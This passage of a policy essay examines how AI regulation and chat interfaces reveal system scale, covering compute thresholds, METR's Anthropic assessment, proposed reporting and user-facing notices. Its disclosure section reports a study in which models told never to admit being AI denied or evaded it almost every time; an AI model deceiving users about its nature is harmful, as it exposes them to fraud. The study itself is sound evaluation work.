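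This duty covers systems that no chat user can try, and they are now well ahead of the public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's index combining many benchmarks into one number. An internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4. California officials will learn only what Anthropic tells them about such a model in a summary of its own assessment.

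Brookings describes California's choice as a bet on disclosure over control. The reports are supposed to supply the information that later policy will need, but that depends on the law covering the right models.

### A law about the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

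OpenAI will have to assess risks to elections, minors and users' wellbeing, among other things, and pay for independent audits. The Commission and the national regulator get the full reports, but OpenAI may remove confidential material from the public versions. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that OpenAI must publish a repository of its advertisements, and that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks.

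*ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared about 159.1 million monthly recipients of ChatGPT search, more than three times the threshold for designation. That count excludes people who chat without triggering a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call this group the larger part of ChatGPT's audience. They say it remains open whether the chat function will be designated separately, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a system "related" to search.

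The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online services, reached ChatGPT, the world's most popular chatbot, through its search function. This is probably because lawmakers wrote the act's categories before ChatGPT existed, with search engines and social networks in mind, so the case is weak evidence that the chat interface misled anyone.

A threshold based on users also misses systems that are powerful but not popular. Claude had 56 million monthly users worldwide but was probably well short of the 45 million threshold in the EU. An unreleased model has no public users.

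### Testing the compute threshold

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high.

The comparison with SB 53 is fair only if Anthropic's figure and the statute count the same training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the statute counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anthropic's figure also includes later training, according to a clarification on X linked in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall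 outside California's definition of a frontier model.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 may differ on whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. A recital to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate such data, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. A company that used a very large model to write training text for a smaller one might therefore count that computation only under the EU law.

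Anthropic probably still has to comply with SB 53 for some models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training compute from outside, points out in reply to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic also publishes long safety documents for models that may be below it. The law would leave a bigger gap if a developer kept every training run under the threshold. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company could do that and stay at the frontier, because better training methods now matter more than the size of a single run.

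Officials also can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Willison (2025) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025, after he had published an article about Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it was not a 10^26 model. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, three times the threshold, but he halved his estimate of the chips involved after Kaplan's post. From 2027, a California agency has to recommend updates to the definition of a covered model each year. The factors that Goodwin (2025) lists include whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they mostly can't do at present.

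Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, and a draft federal bill it circulated in October uses that number. David Sacks, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), objects that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. Both sides have a point. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If that happened every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of gains, and by then many small companies could be above it.

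### What training compute leaves out

Even an accurate count of training operations describes a model before anyone uses it. Two standard approximations show how quickly use can overtake training. For a model with *N* active parameters trained on *D* tokens:

training operations ≈ 6*ND*

inference operations ≈ 2*N* for each token processed

Inference has therefore used as much computation as training once the model has processed 3*D* tokens. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold and above Europe's. If people have a billion exchanges a day with it, each as long as the 11,500-token heat pump example, inference catches up with training in 13 days (longer with caching), and this doesn't trigger any reporting requirement.

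The count of training operations also stays the same whether the model answers a recipe question or runs in 10,000 copies for 88 hours. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, the number of agents, their tools and how long they run may matter more than how the model was trained. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The AI Act does let the Commission consider a model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users when deciding whether to add a model below 10^25 operations.

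Replacing training compute with another single number wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. But GPT-4.5 was the weaker model, scoring only 137 on AECI against o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

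Training compute is still useful as a first filter, since developers can estimate it before they start and duties based on it apply before the public has access. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But that view supports measuring how a company uses all its computation, which outsiders can only guess at. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so researchers work from power capacity and spending. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference.

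### What an invited evaluator saw

In 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, was invited into Anthropic and got a closer view of an AI company than these laws gave any regulator. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

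METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is that AECI scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast, although that figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's best guess was that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

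METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its judgment. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

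The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

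An earlier company report had also needed outside review. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and accepted its conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. That exercise assessed whether agents used inside the companies might misbehave, whereas the November exercise dealt with how to build better models faster, which would be valuable information to rivals.

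An invited evaluator also has no power to demand access. Anthropic chose to let METR in. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for this and suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

### What investors, the FTC and the public can learn

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, to disclose that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. A securities filing carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. But a company only has to disclose what matters to investors, which may exclude harms that cost it little. A developer that raises all its money privately does not have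 to file an S-1.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions without alleging that they broke the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement, process what people type, and affect children. These are good questions about the whole system, but the FTC must protect trade secrets, and such studies are slow. A similar study of social media took from December 2020 to September 2024, which is longer than ChatGPT took to reach 800 million weekly users after its launch.

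Energy reports are more regular but aren't linked to one another. Operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report each site's energy and water use to a European database every year, but the public sees only combined figures. Under the AI Act, a model's developer documents the energy used to create it. An official couldn't learn from either report how much electricity it takes to run ChatGPT, because one covers a data centre with many uses and the other covers a model before its release.

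The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. The index doesn't measure safety, so IBM's high score doesn't mean its models are less risky.

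| Measure of scale | What regulators can get under these laws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People served | EU users of ChatGPT's search function | Other chat users, and people who reach the model through another company's product |
| Computation | Training operations for the largest models, and a benchmark for inference | Total inference, and the agents' share of it |
| Physical resources | Energy used to develop a model, and energy used by a data centre | Energy used to run one service |
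| Human work | Nothing specific to AI | Number, pay and location of raters and labellers |
| Capability beyond the chat window | Companies' own summaries of risk, including from internal use | Test results for unreleased models, unless the company includes them |

A lack of information explains these gaps better than a misleading chat window does. Lawmakers who asked about training operations clearly knew the system was more than a chat partner. They wrote their rules when training seemed the best guide to what a model could do, and companies have since put much more computation into reasoning and agents.

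The chat format could still affect which questions officials think to ask. The experiment suggested earlier for the public would also work with officials, who would draft an information request to a provider after seeing either a chat window or an agents' log. If those who saw the log asked much more often about inference and agents, the chat window would be part of the reason officials overlook these topics.

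### Objections to wider reporting

Companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic had a good reason for its redactions, and a regulator that forced disclosure of the details could speed up the race it was worried about. Most measures of scale reveal far less than those details would. A total for inference doesn't explain how to train a model, though a rival could divide it by the number of messages to estimate what each reply costs. Regulators could receive exact totals and publish rounded ones. Companies are also sometimes more willing to share than they admit. 机器之心 describes pretraining loss as among the most sensitive data a laboratory has, yet OpenAI published its record in November 2026 and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

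Security concerns justify delaying public disclosure more than they justify withholding information altogether. If a provider announced that it had loosened a filter on cyberattack requests, attackers would learn of the change too. The provider could tell the regulator at once and the public a month later. Regulators are also targets for data theft, so they should collect totals and leave conversations and detailed logs with the company.

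The cost to a large provider would mostly be low, since it already counts tokens for billing. Dividing computation by type of work is harder. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every workload by type and publish the shares that go to research, customers and other uses. They admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Sacks's worry about start-ups is a reason to set the threshold by revenue or users, as SB 53 and the DSA do, rather than by training compute alone.

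Officials may also collect figures and never use them. The four-year FTC study shows how this can happen, or nearly happen. Giving outsiders access to data helps. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

Kaplan raises a subtler problem with pretraining loss that also applies to other measures. Once a number becomes a limit, companies have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. Customers don't care about loss, so making it look worse barely hurts a company's business. Total energy is harder to fake because the electricity supplier also records it. Companies also have less reason to manipulate a number if crossing a threshold has no automatic consequences.

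Finally, a reporting law can displace a stronger one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and could forestall tougher rules later. Better reporting forms won't remove this serious political risk, but lawmakers could reduce it by stating in a reporting law that the law doesn't prevent other safety rules.

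### A short report on scale

A provider could cover most of the missing information in seven entries, filed every three months.

| Entry | What the provider would report | A decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Weekly and monthly users by country, and the number of businesses using the API | Whether duties based on reach apply |
| Message volume | Messages typed by people, counted separately from calls made by agents | How many people a rare fault would affect |
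| Computation for inference | Chip-hours by type of chip, and tokens read and written by each model | Whether training compute still describes the system |
| Agent use | Agents' share of inference, typical and longest running times, and use inside the company | Whether to test agents as well as chat |
| Total energy | Megawatt-hours by region, with cooling, split between training and inference | Power lines, water permits and emissions |
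| Serious incidents | Number per million conversations, with the error rates of the method that found them | Whether to open an investigation |
| Material changes | Date, users affected and purpose of any important change to the model, system prompt, router or safety checks | Whether earlier test results still hold |

The last entry needs to define a material change, or companies will report either everything or nothing. A change could count as material if it moves more than 1% of users to a different model, or shifts the results of an agreed set of tests by more than an agreed amount. If that amount were 2%, the line that reduced Claude Code's performance by 3% in April 2026 would have counted, but only if Anthropic had run its broader tests before the change instead of after it.

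Suppose a provider reports that its users rose from 100 million to 105 million in a quarter, while its inference doubled and agents' share of it rose from 30% to 60%. If total inference grew from 100 units to 200, agents' use grew from 30 units to 120, and all other use grew only from 70 to 80. An official who saw only the user count would think little had changed, although agent use had quadrupled.

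Any provider with either 45 million monthly users in the EU or $500 million in annual revenue could be required to file. Because meeting either test would be enough, the requirement would cover a company with few customers and very many agents. Regulators would receive all seven entries in full, and the public would see rounded figures for the first six and a dated list of changes.

Someone also has to check the numbers. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor measures like these. A regulator could appoint such evaluators itself, so that their access would no longer depend on the company's invitation.

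Auditors could also check the entries against one another. If a provider reports running 100,000 chips around the clock for a 91-day quarter, and each draws 1.2 kilowatts including its share of the host machine's power, the chips would use about 262 gigawatt-hours. Adding 20% for cooling and power losses brings the total to 314. If the provider reports using only 150 gigawatt-hours, either the chips were idle for much of the time or the provider has left out a data centre.

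## Notices and design changes in the chat window, and whether they work

Hardly any chat users will read a provider's quarterly report to a regulator, so a provider that wants to correct users' mistaken beliefs has to do it in the chat window, with a notice or a design change. Each kind of notice corrects a different mistake, though people tend to lump them together as "transparency".

| Kind of notice | Example | Mistake it could correct | What users learn about scale |
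|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You are talking to an AI" | Thinking that a person is replying | Nothing |
| Reliability | "This AI can make mistakes" | Believing a false answer | Nothing |
| Configuration | The model's name, or its instructions | Thinking that the same model always answers, with no instructions | That several models lie behind one window |
| Resources | "This reply used 0.3 Wh" | Misjudging how much electricity a reply takes | Their own share, but not the total |
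| Interests | "Sponsored" | Taking paid advice for neutral advice | Nothing |

Lawmakers most often require a notice that the user is talking to an AI, as in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. A provider could put the same notice on a small model that runs on one phone and on a service with a billion users, so nobody can tell from it how many other people the model is answering, how much computation it uses or who wrote its instructions.

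Most chatbot users don't need a notice that they are talking to an AI, since very few think a person is writing the answers. The notice matters more on a customer service line, where callers may well expect a person.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI

People can't see an on-screen AI label during a phone call, and a business that builds on another company's model can leave the label off. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Disclosure by Design* that a model should say it is an AI whenever a user asks directly. It could still play a maths tutor or a girlfriend, but it would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

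The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether six models do this in text. They asked each model 20 versions of the question under 35 different system prompts, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. They also tested two of the models aloud with six synthetic voices, which made 42,000 cases.

When the system prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. EVI, a model from the voice company Hume, did so much less often. Giving the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most models in text. An instruction to stay in character lowered it further, and an instruction never to admit to being an AI brought it below 1.5% for every model. Even when the researchers began the system prompt with "Always disclose you are AI when asked", the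 rate stayed below 25% if the prompt also told the model never to admit it.

The study counted evasive replies as failures, so a 50% failure rate does not mean that a model claimed to be human half the time. Each question was asked only once per conversation, in English. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones that may do better.

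The results still suggest that someone in doubt can believe a chatbot that says it is an AI. A denial is almost no evidence of a human, because a fraudster can produce one by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Gausen and colleagues would rather have developers train models to disclose that they are AI when asked, whatever the system prompt says. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear what sounds like their kidnapped child on the phone.

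### Reminders for people in distress

New York and California are asking companies to remind people periodically that chatbots are not real, according to WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo objected in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think the reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, and doubt they would greatly reduce the risks for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

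The argument is plausible. Someone who has chosen an AI companion because they have nobody else learns nothing new from hearing that it isn't human, and may feel worse for hearing it every few hours. But this is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the two researchers still think reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies choose the wording and timing carefully. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want research on which phrasing works best and how reminders affect emotional dependence.

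California's law for companion chatbots combines two messages for minors, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, which the user probably knows, and a suggestion to take a break, which the user can act on. A good trial would test them separately. Researchers could randomly assign consenting adult users to get one message, the other, both or neither, and offer a fifth group contact with a person. They should measure distress and loneliness several weeks later, as well as time spent chatting, because a lonely user who closes the app is not necessarily better off.

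### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a reliability notice in Germany in October 2023. They showed 508 people a conversation in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (*p* = 0.11) or how credible they found its information (*p* = 0.15). The differences were small, at about 0.14 and 0.12 of a standard deviation. With 508 people, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, so they may have missed a slight effect. People's trust was far more closely related to their existing attitude to chatbots than to the warning.

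Many participants seem not to have taken in the warning, since 55% failed the attention check. The warning had no significant effect even among those who passed. Greussing and colleagues suggest that it was too general, which is also true of the small print in most chat windows.

All the information in this experiment was correct, so readers who trusted it less because of the warning would have been mistaken. A useful warning lowers belief in false answers more than in true ones, but this experiment couldn't test for that because it included no false answers.

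A warning is more useful for deciding which replies to check if it appears only on doubtful ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 replies are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, a reply with the warning still has a 5% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that software flags only doubtful replies, catching 30 of the 50 wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 95 of the 950 right ones. A flagged reply then has a 24% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged reply about 2%. The danger is that readers may stop checking unflagged replies, 20 of which are wrong.

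The second experiment in *AI talking science* tested the effect of the display. In February 2024, 1,059 people read the same sunscreen information from either ChatAI or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Half saw the text appear gradually, with typing indicators, and the rest saw it all at once under headings. People trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), so telling people that a source is an AI changes how they judge it. But they also found the gradual version more objective, trustworthy and credible, whoever the source was. The researchers had expected it to seem less objective. A provider can therefore add a notice that makes people more cautious while keeping an animation that makes them less cautious.

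### When explanations confuse people

A more ambitious remedy is to explain how the system reached its answer. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot that was designed to be transparent about how it recommends laptops. It ranked laptops by fixed rules, showed users how it had interpreted their requests, and had a "Why this ranking?" button that opened a chart and a table of scores.

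That explanation caused the most severe problem in the study, rated 3 on a scale where 4 is critical, and four of the seven participants ran into it. The table used "penalties" to show how far each laptop fell short, and one participant asked why the price penalty was 34%. The same person was confused that laptops lost points for too little storage, since they had never asked for storage. The chart was hard to read because three laptops were drawn on top of one another. Three participants who were looking for the explanation opened the comparison screen instead.

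The study had only seven participants, so it can reveal problems but not how common they are, and one researcher did all the coding and rating. Still, it is clear enough that this problem arose because the designers showed the exact numbers their software computes, while the participants wanted to know how well a laptop suited them. Schott and colleagues propose showing matches instead of penalties and asking users to confirm any requirement the software has inferred. Six of the seven participants said they would use or try such an advisor anyway.

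An explanation can also do harm by being persuasive. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites one in which even a meaningless numerical "explanation" led both AI experts and non-experts to trust an AI too much.

Teaching people how the model works takes more time than most users will give it. *PatchLens* describes a tool that shows the words a model is closest to predicting at each layer, and lets people copy part of one calculation into another to see what changes. In sessions of about an hour, 32 non-experts used this tool and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. The PatchLens group then averaged 7.4 out of 13 on a test of how language models work, and the other group averaged 8.7. The gap could be due to chance. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group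 learned.

People explored more with PatchLens. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote their own prompts from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. This would make it a good classroom tool, but someone who just wants a recipe will not spend an hour on it.

### Choosing which seams to show

Designers who accept that they can't explain everything need a way to choose what to explain. *Explainable AI Reloaded* sets out a three-step process for this called Seamful XAI (XAI stands for explainable AI), which Upol Ehsan and several co-authors developed.

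1. Imagine a breakdown. The team asks what could go wrong once people use the system. Users might rely on it too much, for example, or lose a skill.
2. Find the seams behind it. The team asks what it could do to *make* the breakdown happen, and at which stage, from collecting data to updating the finished system. It then writes down the gap between what the designers expect and what could really happen.
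3. Decide what to show. The team reveals a seam if it would help users act on the system's output, contest it or adapt it to their own purposes. It may hide the others.

The question in the second step keeps a team from jumping straight to solutions, though it sounds perverse. One example is the student who gets the same answer from two chatbots and counts that as confirmation. A team that wanted to cause this mistake would run both chatbots on the same model and give them different names. The designers assume that people judge each reply by itself, but people compare replies. If the chat window named the underlying model, the student could see that both replies came from the same one and try a different model or a textbook. The location of the data centre would fail the test in the third step, because it wouldn't change what the student does.

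Ehsan and co-authors tried the process with 43 people. In their scenario, lending software rejects one of a bank's best customers, and the loan officer sees nothing wrong in the software's explanation. Participants came up with 85 seams and chose to show 47. They found the process easy to learn and thought the seams would help people judge when to rely on the software. Most were researchers, designers and other professionals, and only five were loan officers. The study stopped at the design stage, so it can't show whether officers who see the seams make better decisions.

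Even a good process is weak at the third step, because the people who choose what to show usually work for the provider. They have an obvious reason to hide a commission, though little reason to hide a seam between two databases.

Some evidence from outside chat suggests that people will use a seam if it gives them control. Gelosi's *Seams as Trace Infrastructure* describes software that designs shelves around the outlines of a person's belongings. One of the five participants couldn't understand why the software gave such large compartments to the small, delicate bones she owned. After seeing the intermediate steps, she trimmed the outlines, and the compartments shrank.

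### A dashboard of what the model infers

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts how the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese in 2023 what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she mentioned a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. Portuguese grammar revealed a guess about her gender that an English speaker would not have seen.

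Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed giving chatbots a dashboard, as cars have fuel gauges. One part would show what the model infers about the user, such as age or country. Another would show the state of the system, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. They called the idea "tentative and untested". They also warned that some accurate information would be unwelcome. For example, a programmer might not enjoy seeing an assistant's estimate of their skill.

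*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that a Harvard laboratory built on an open model, Llama 2. Small classifiers called linear probes read the model's internal numbers during the conversation and estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard shows each estimate with a confidence percentage. Users can also set an attribute themselves, for example to 100% male. The software then changes the model's internal numbers to match, and the model writes a new answer.

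Nineteen people used the prototype to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the prototype's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed why. He had also asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.

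Seven participants said the dashboard, which showed the model's guesses about them, made the chatbot more transparent. Seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. Participants' trust in the chatbot reflected the model's actual behavior, rising when the guesses were right and often falling when they discovered stereotypes.

The dashboard study offers better evidence than most of the proposals in this area have, because participants corrected a false belief and then used what they had learned. One said, "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you". But there were only 19 participants, 16 of them students or researchers, and they were describing their own impressions. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations. Weaver reports that some participants at a 2025 workshop on the dashboard thought such probes may reflect stereotypes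 more than insight.

A dashboard would be most useful where the provider has the least reason to offer one. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who imagines a car dealer's chatbot that uses a friendly conversation to work out how much a buyer is willing to spend. The buyer would want a dashboard to show that number, which the dealer would prefer to keep hidden.

### Fires, generators and a clapping employee

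None of these designs shows users anything about electricity, data centres or human work. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, want the interface to show these through metaphors. A chatbot could appear as a fire or a generator to signify its environmental impact, or as a data centre to emphasise that it processes data. They also suggest making the chatbot so human that it becomes unsettling. It might appear as a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, to expose how hollow a chatbot's praise is. Some of their sketches are short animations that play while the model is working.

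The paper proposes design ideas and leaves user tests to future work. A metaphor can mislead as easily as a friendly face can. A roaring fire beside a recipe request would exaggerate the electricity used, and the same fire during a long agent session would hide how much more the agent uses. The picture would have to grow with the energy used, like the string in Weiser's laboratory that spun faster when the network was busy. Human work is harder to draw, because an animation can show that raters exist, but people would need words and figures to learn what the raters earn.

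### Friction and energy labels

So and colleagues accept that their metaphors would slow people down, and they see this as a benefit. They cite research in which people relied on AI less when an interface showed them several answers instead of one. Orlowski also argues for friction in the hope that it will make people rely on AI less.

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people AI advice, either with an ordinary explanation or in a way that made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Although the system was not a chatbot, chatbot providers would face the same problem, because a company that keeps whatever its users rate highest will remove the most effective designs.

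Researchers who test friction in chat should therefore count how many users leave, as well as how many wrong answers users accept. Suppose that 1,000 users would accept 100 wrong answers, and that a pause halves this to 50. If 300 of them move to a rival chatbot without the pause, those who stay accept 35 wrong answers and those who leave accept 30, for a total of 65. The pause then reduces the number of accepted wrong answers by 35 instead of 50. A rule requiring every provider to use the pause would avoid this loss.

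A test of energy labels has to measure how much energy people think they use and how much they think the whole service uses, since a label may correct one belief and distort the other. An experiment could show one group no label, a second group the energy used for each reply, and a third group that figure next to the total for the whole service. Participants would then estimate both quantities. The researchers should also record whether people switch to a smaller model, start new sessions or stop using the service.

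A person could do little with an energy label on an ordinary chat reply. Users of coding agents, however, can save energy by starting fresh sessions. A provider could show energy use only when an agent session grows long, next to a button that starts a new one.

### One reply, redesigned

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a dehumidifier under £200 for a damp flat. They have used up their daily allowance, so the service switches them to a smaller model. The model reads three web pages and suggests three machines, the first from a shop that pays the provider a commission. In an ordinary chat window, the user might see a few fluent paragraphs, some links and a line of small print. The redesigned reply adds three sentences, and users can ask for more detail on each.

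| Item | Shown with the reply | Shown on request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | "A smaller model wrote this because you reached your limit." | The model's name, and when the limit resets | Ask again later, before spending the money |
| Sources | "Two of the three pages belong to the maker." | Every page the model read, with the passage behind each figure | Look for an independent review |
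| Commercial interest | "We earn a commission on the first machine, not on the other two." | The size of the commission, and any instructions about which products to favour | Check the price elsewhere, or ask for a list that ignores commissions |

The additions come to 32 words, and the user can act on all of them. The user can't act on several other facts. They opened a chatbot on purpose, so "this is an AI" would change nothing. The software can drop the general warning about mistakes if it has something specific to flag, such as two pages that disagree about running costs. The electricity used for one reply, the data centre's location and the number of raters belong on a page about the whole service, where journalists and officials can find them.

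Whether the design works would depend on three details. The provider's software has to write the notes from its own records, because a model's account of its own answer is unreliable. The sentence about commission has to be in plain view, since many people in Tang and colleagues' experiment noticed no ads despite a disclosure in the corner of the screen. The software should also check that each linked passage contains the figure beside it, since Li and Aral found that invented links raise trust as much as real ones.

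No notice would fix a sales pitch that praises one dehumidifier and criticises the other two. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment sold sponsored books in this way. To fix it, the provider would have to describe all three dehumidifiers by the same facts, such as price, noise and litres of water removed a day.

To test the design, researchers could give half of a large group the new reply and the other half the ordinary one. Some replies would contain a wrong running cost that the linked page contradicts. The researchers would count how many people catch the error, how many can say afterwards which machine earned the commission, and how many give up before choosing. The new reply fails, even if people like it, if it raises trust in the wrong answers as much as in the right ones.

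### Overload, habituation and blame

Too many notices could overwhelm people. Putting the detail in a second layer helps, because most people can ignore it. TalkTuner similarly shows only its top guess for each attribute unless the user opens a menu. Viégas and Wattenberg add that a display could also highlight whatever has just changed suddenly, even if it is normally unimportant. But designers can't tell from the layout alone whether they have shown too much. The laptop advisor also had its explanation behind a button, and the explanation still confused people who opened it.

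Habituation is harder to avoid. Gausen and colleagues point out that notices lose their effect as people get used to them. Someone who reads ten replies a day sees a permanent line of small print 3,650 times a year. A sentence shown only when the service switches to a smaller model would appear 73 times if that happened in 2% of replies. The provider then has to show it every time, because a user who has learned to expect it will assume that nothing has changed when it is missing. A provider that sometimes fails to show it leaves people worse off than if it had never shown the sentence at all.

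Notices can also shift blame to users. A company that has warned users about mistakes may find it easier to argue that they should have checked, even when checking would require a doctor or a lawyer. Whether this is fair depends on who can fix the problem more easily. Users can compare dehumidifier prices in a minute, but they can't check from a chat window whether a model gives worse advice to people like them.

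In the dashboard study, one woman found that she got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said that this made her sad. The control let her work around the fault, but it would be unreasonable to expect every woman to use it. Only the developer can fix the model, so a chatbot with such a dashboard should also let users report what they find, and the company should assign someone to act on their reports.
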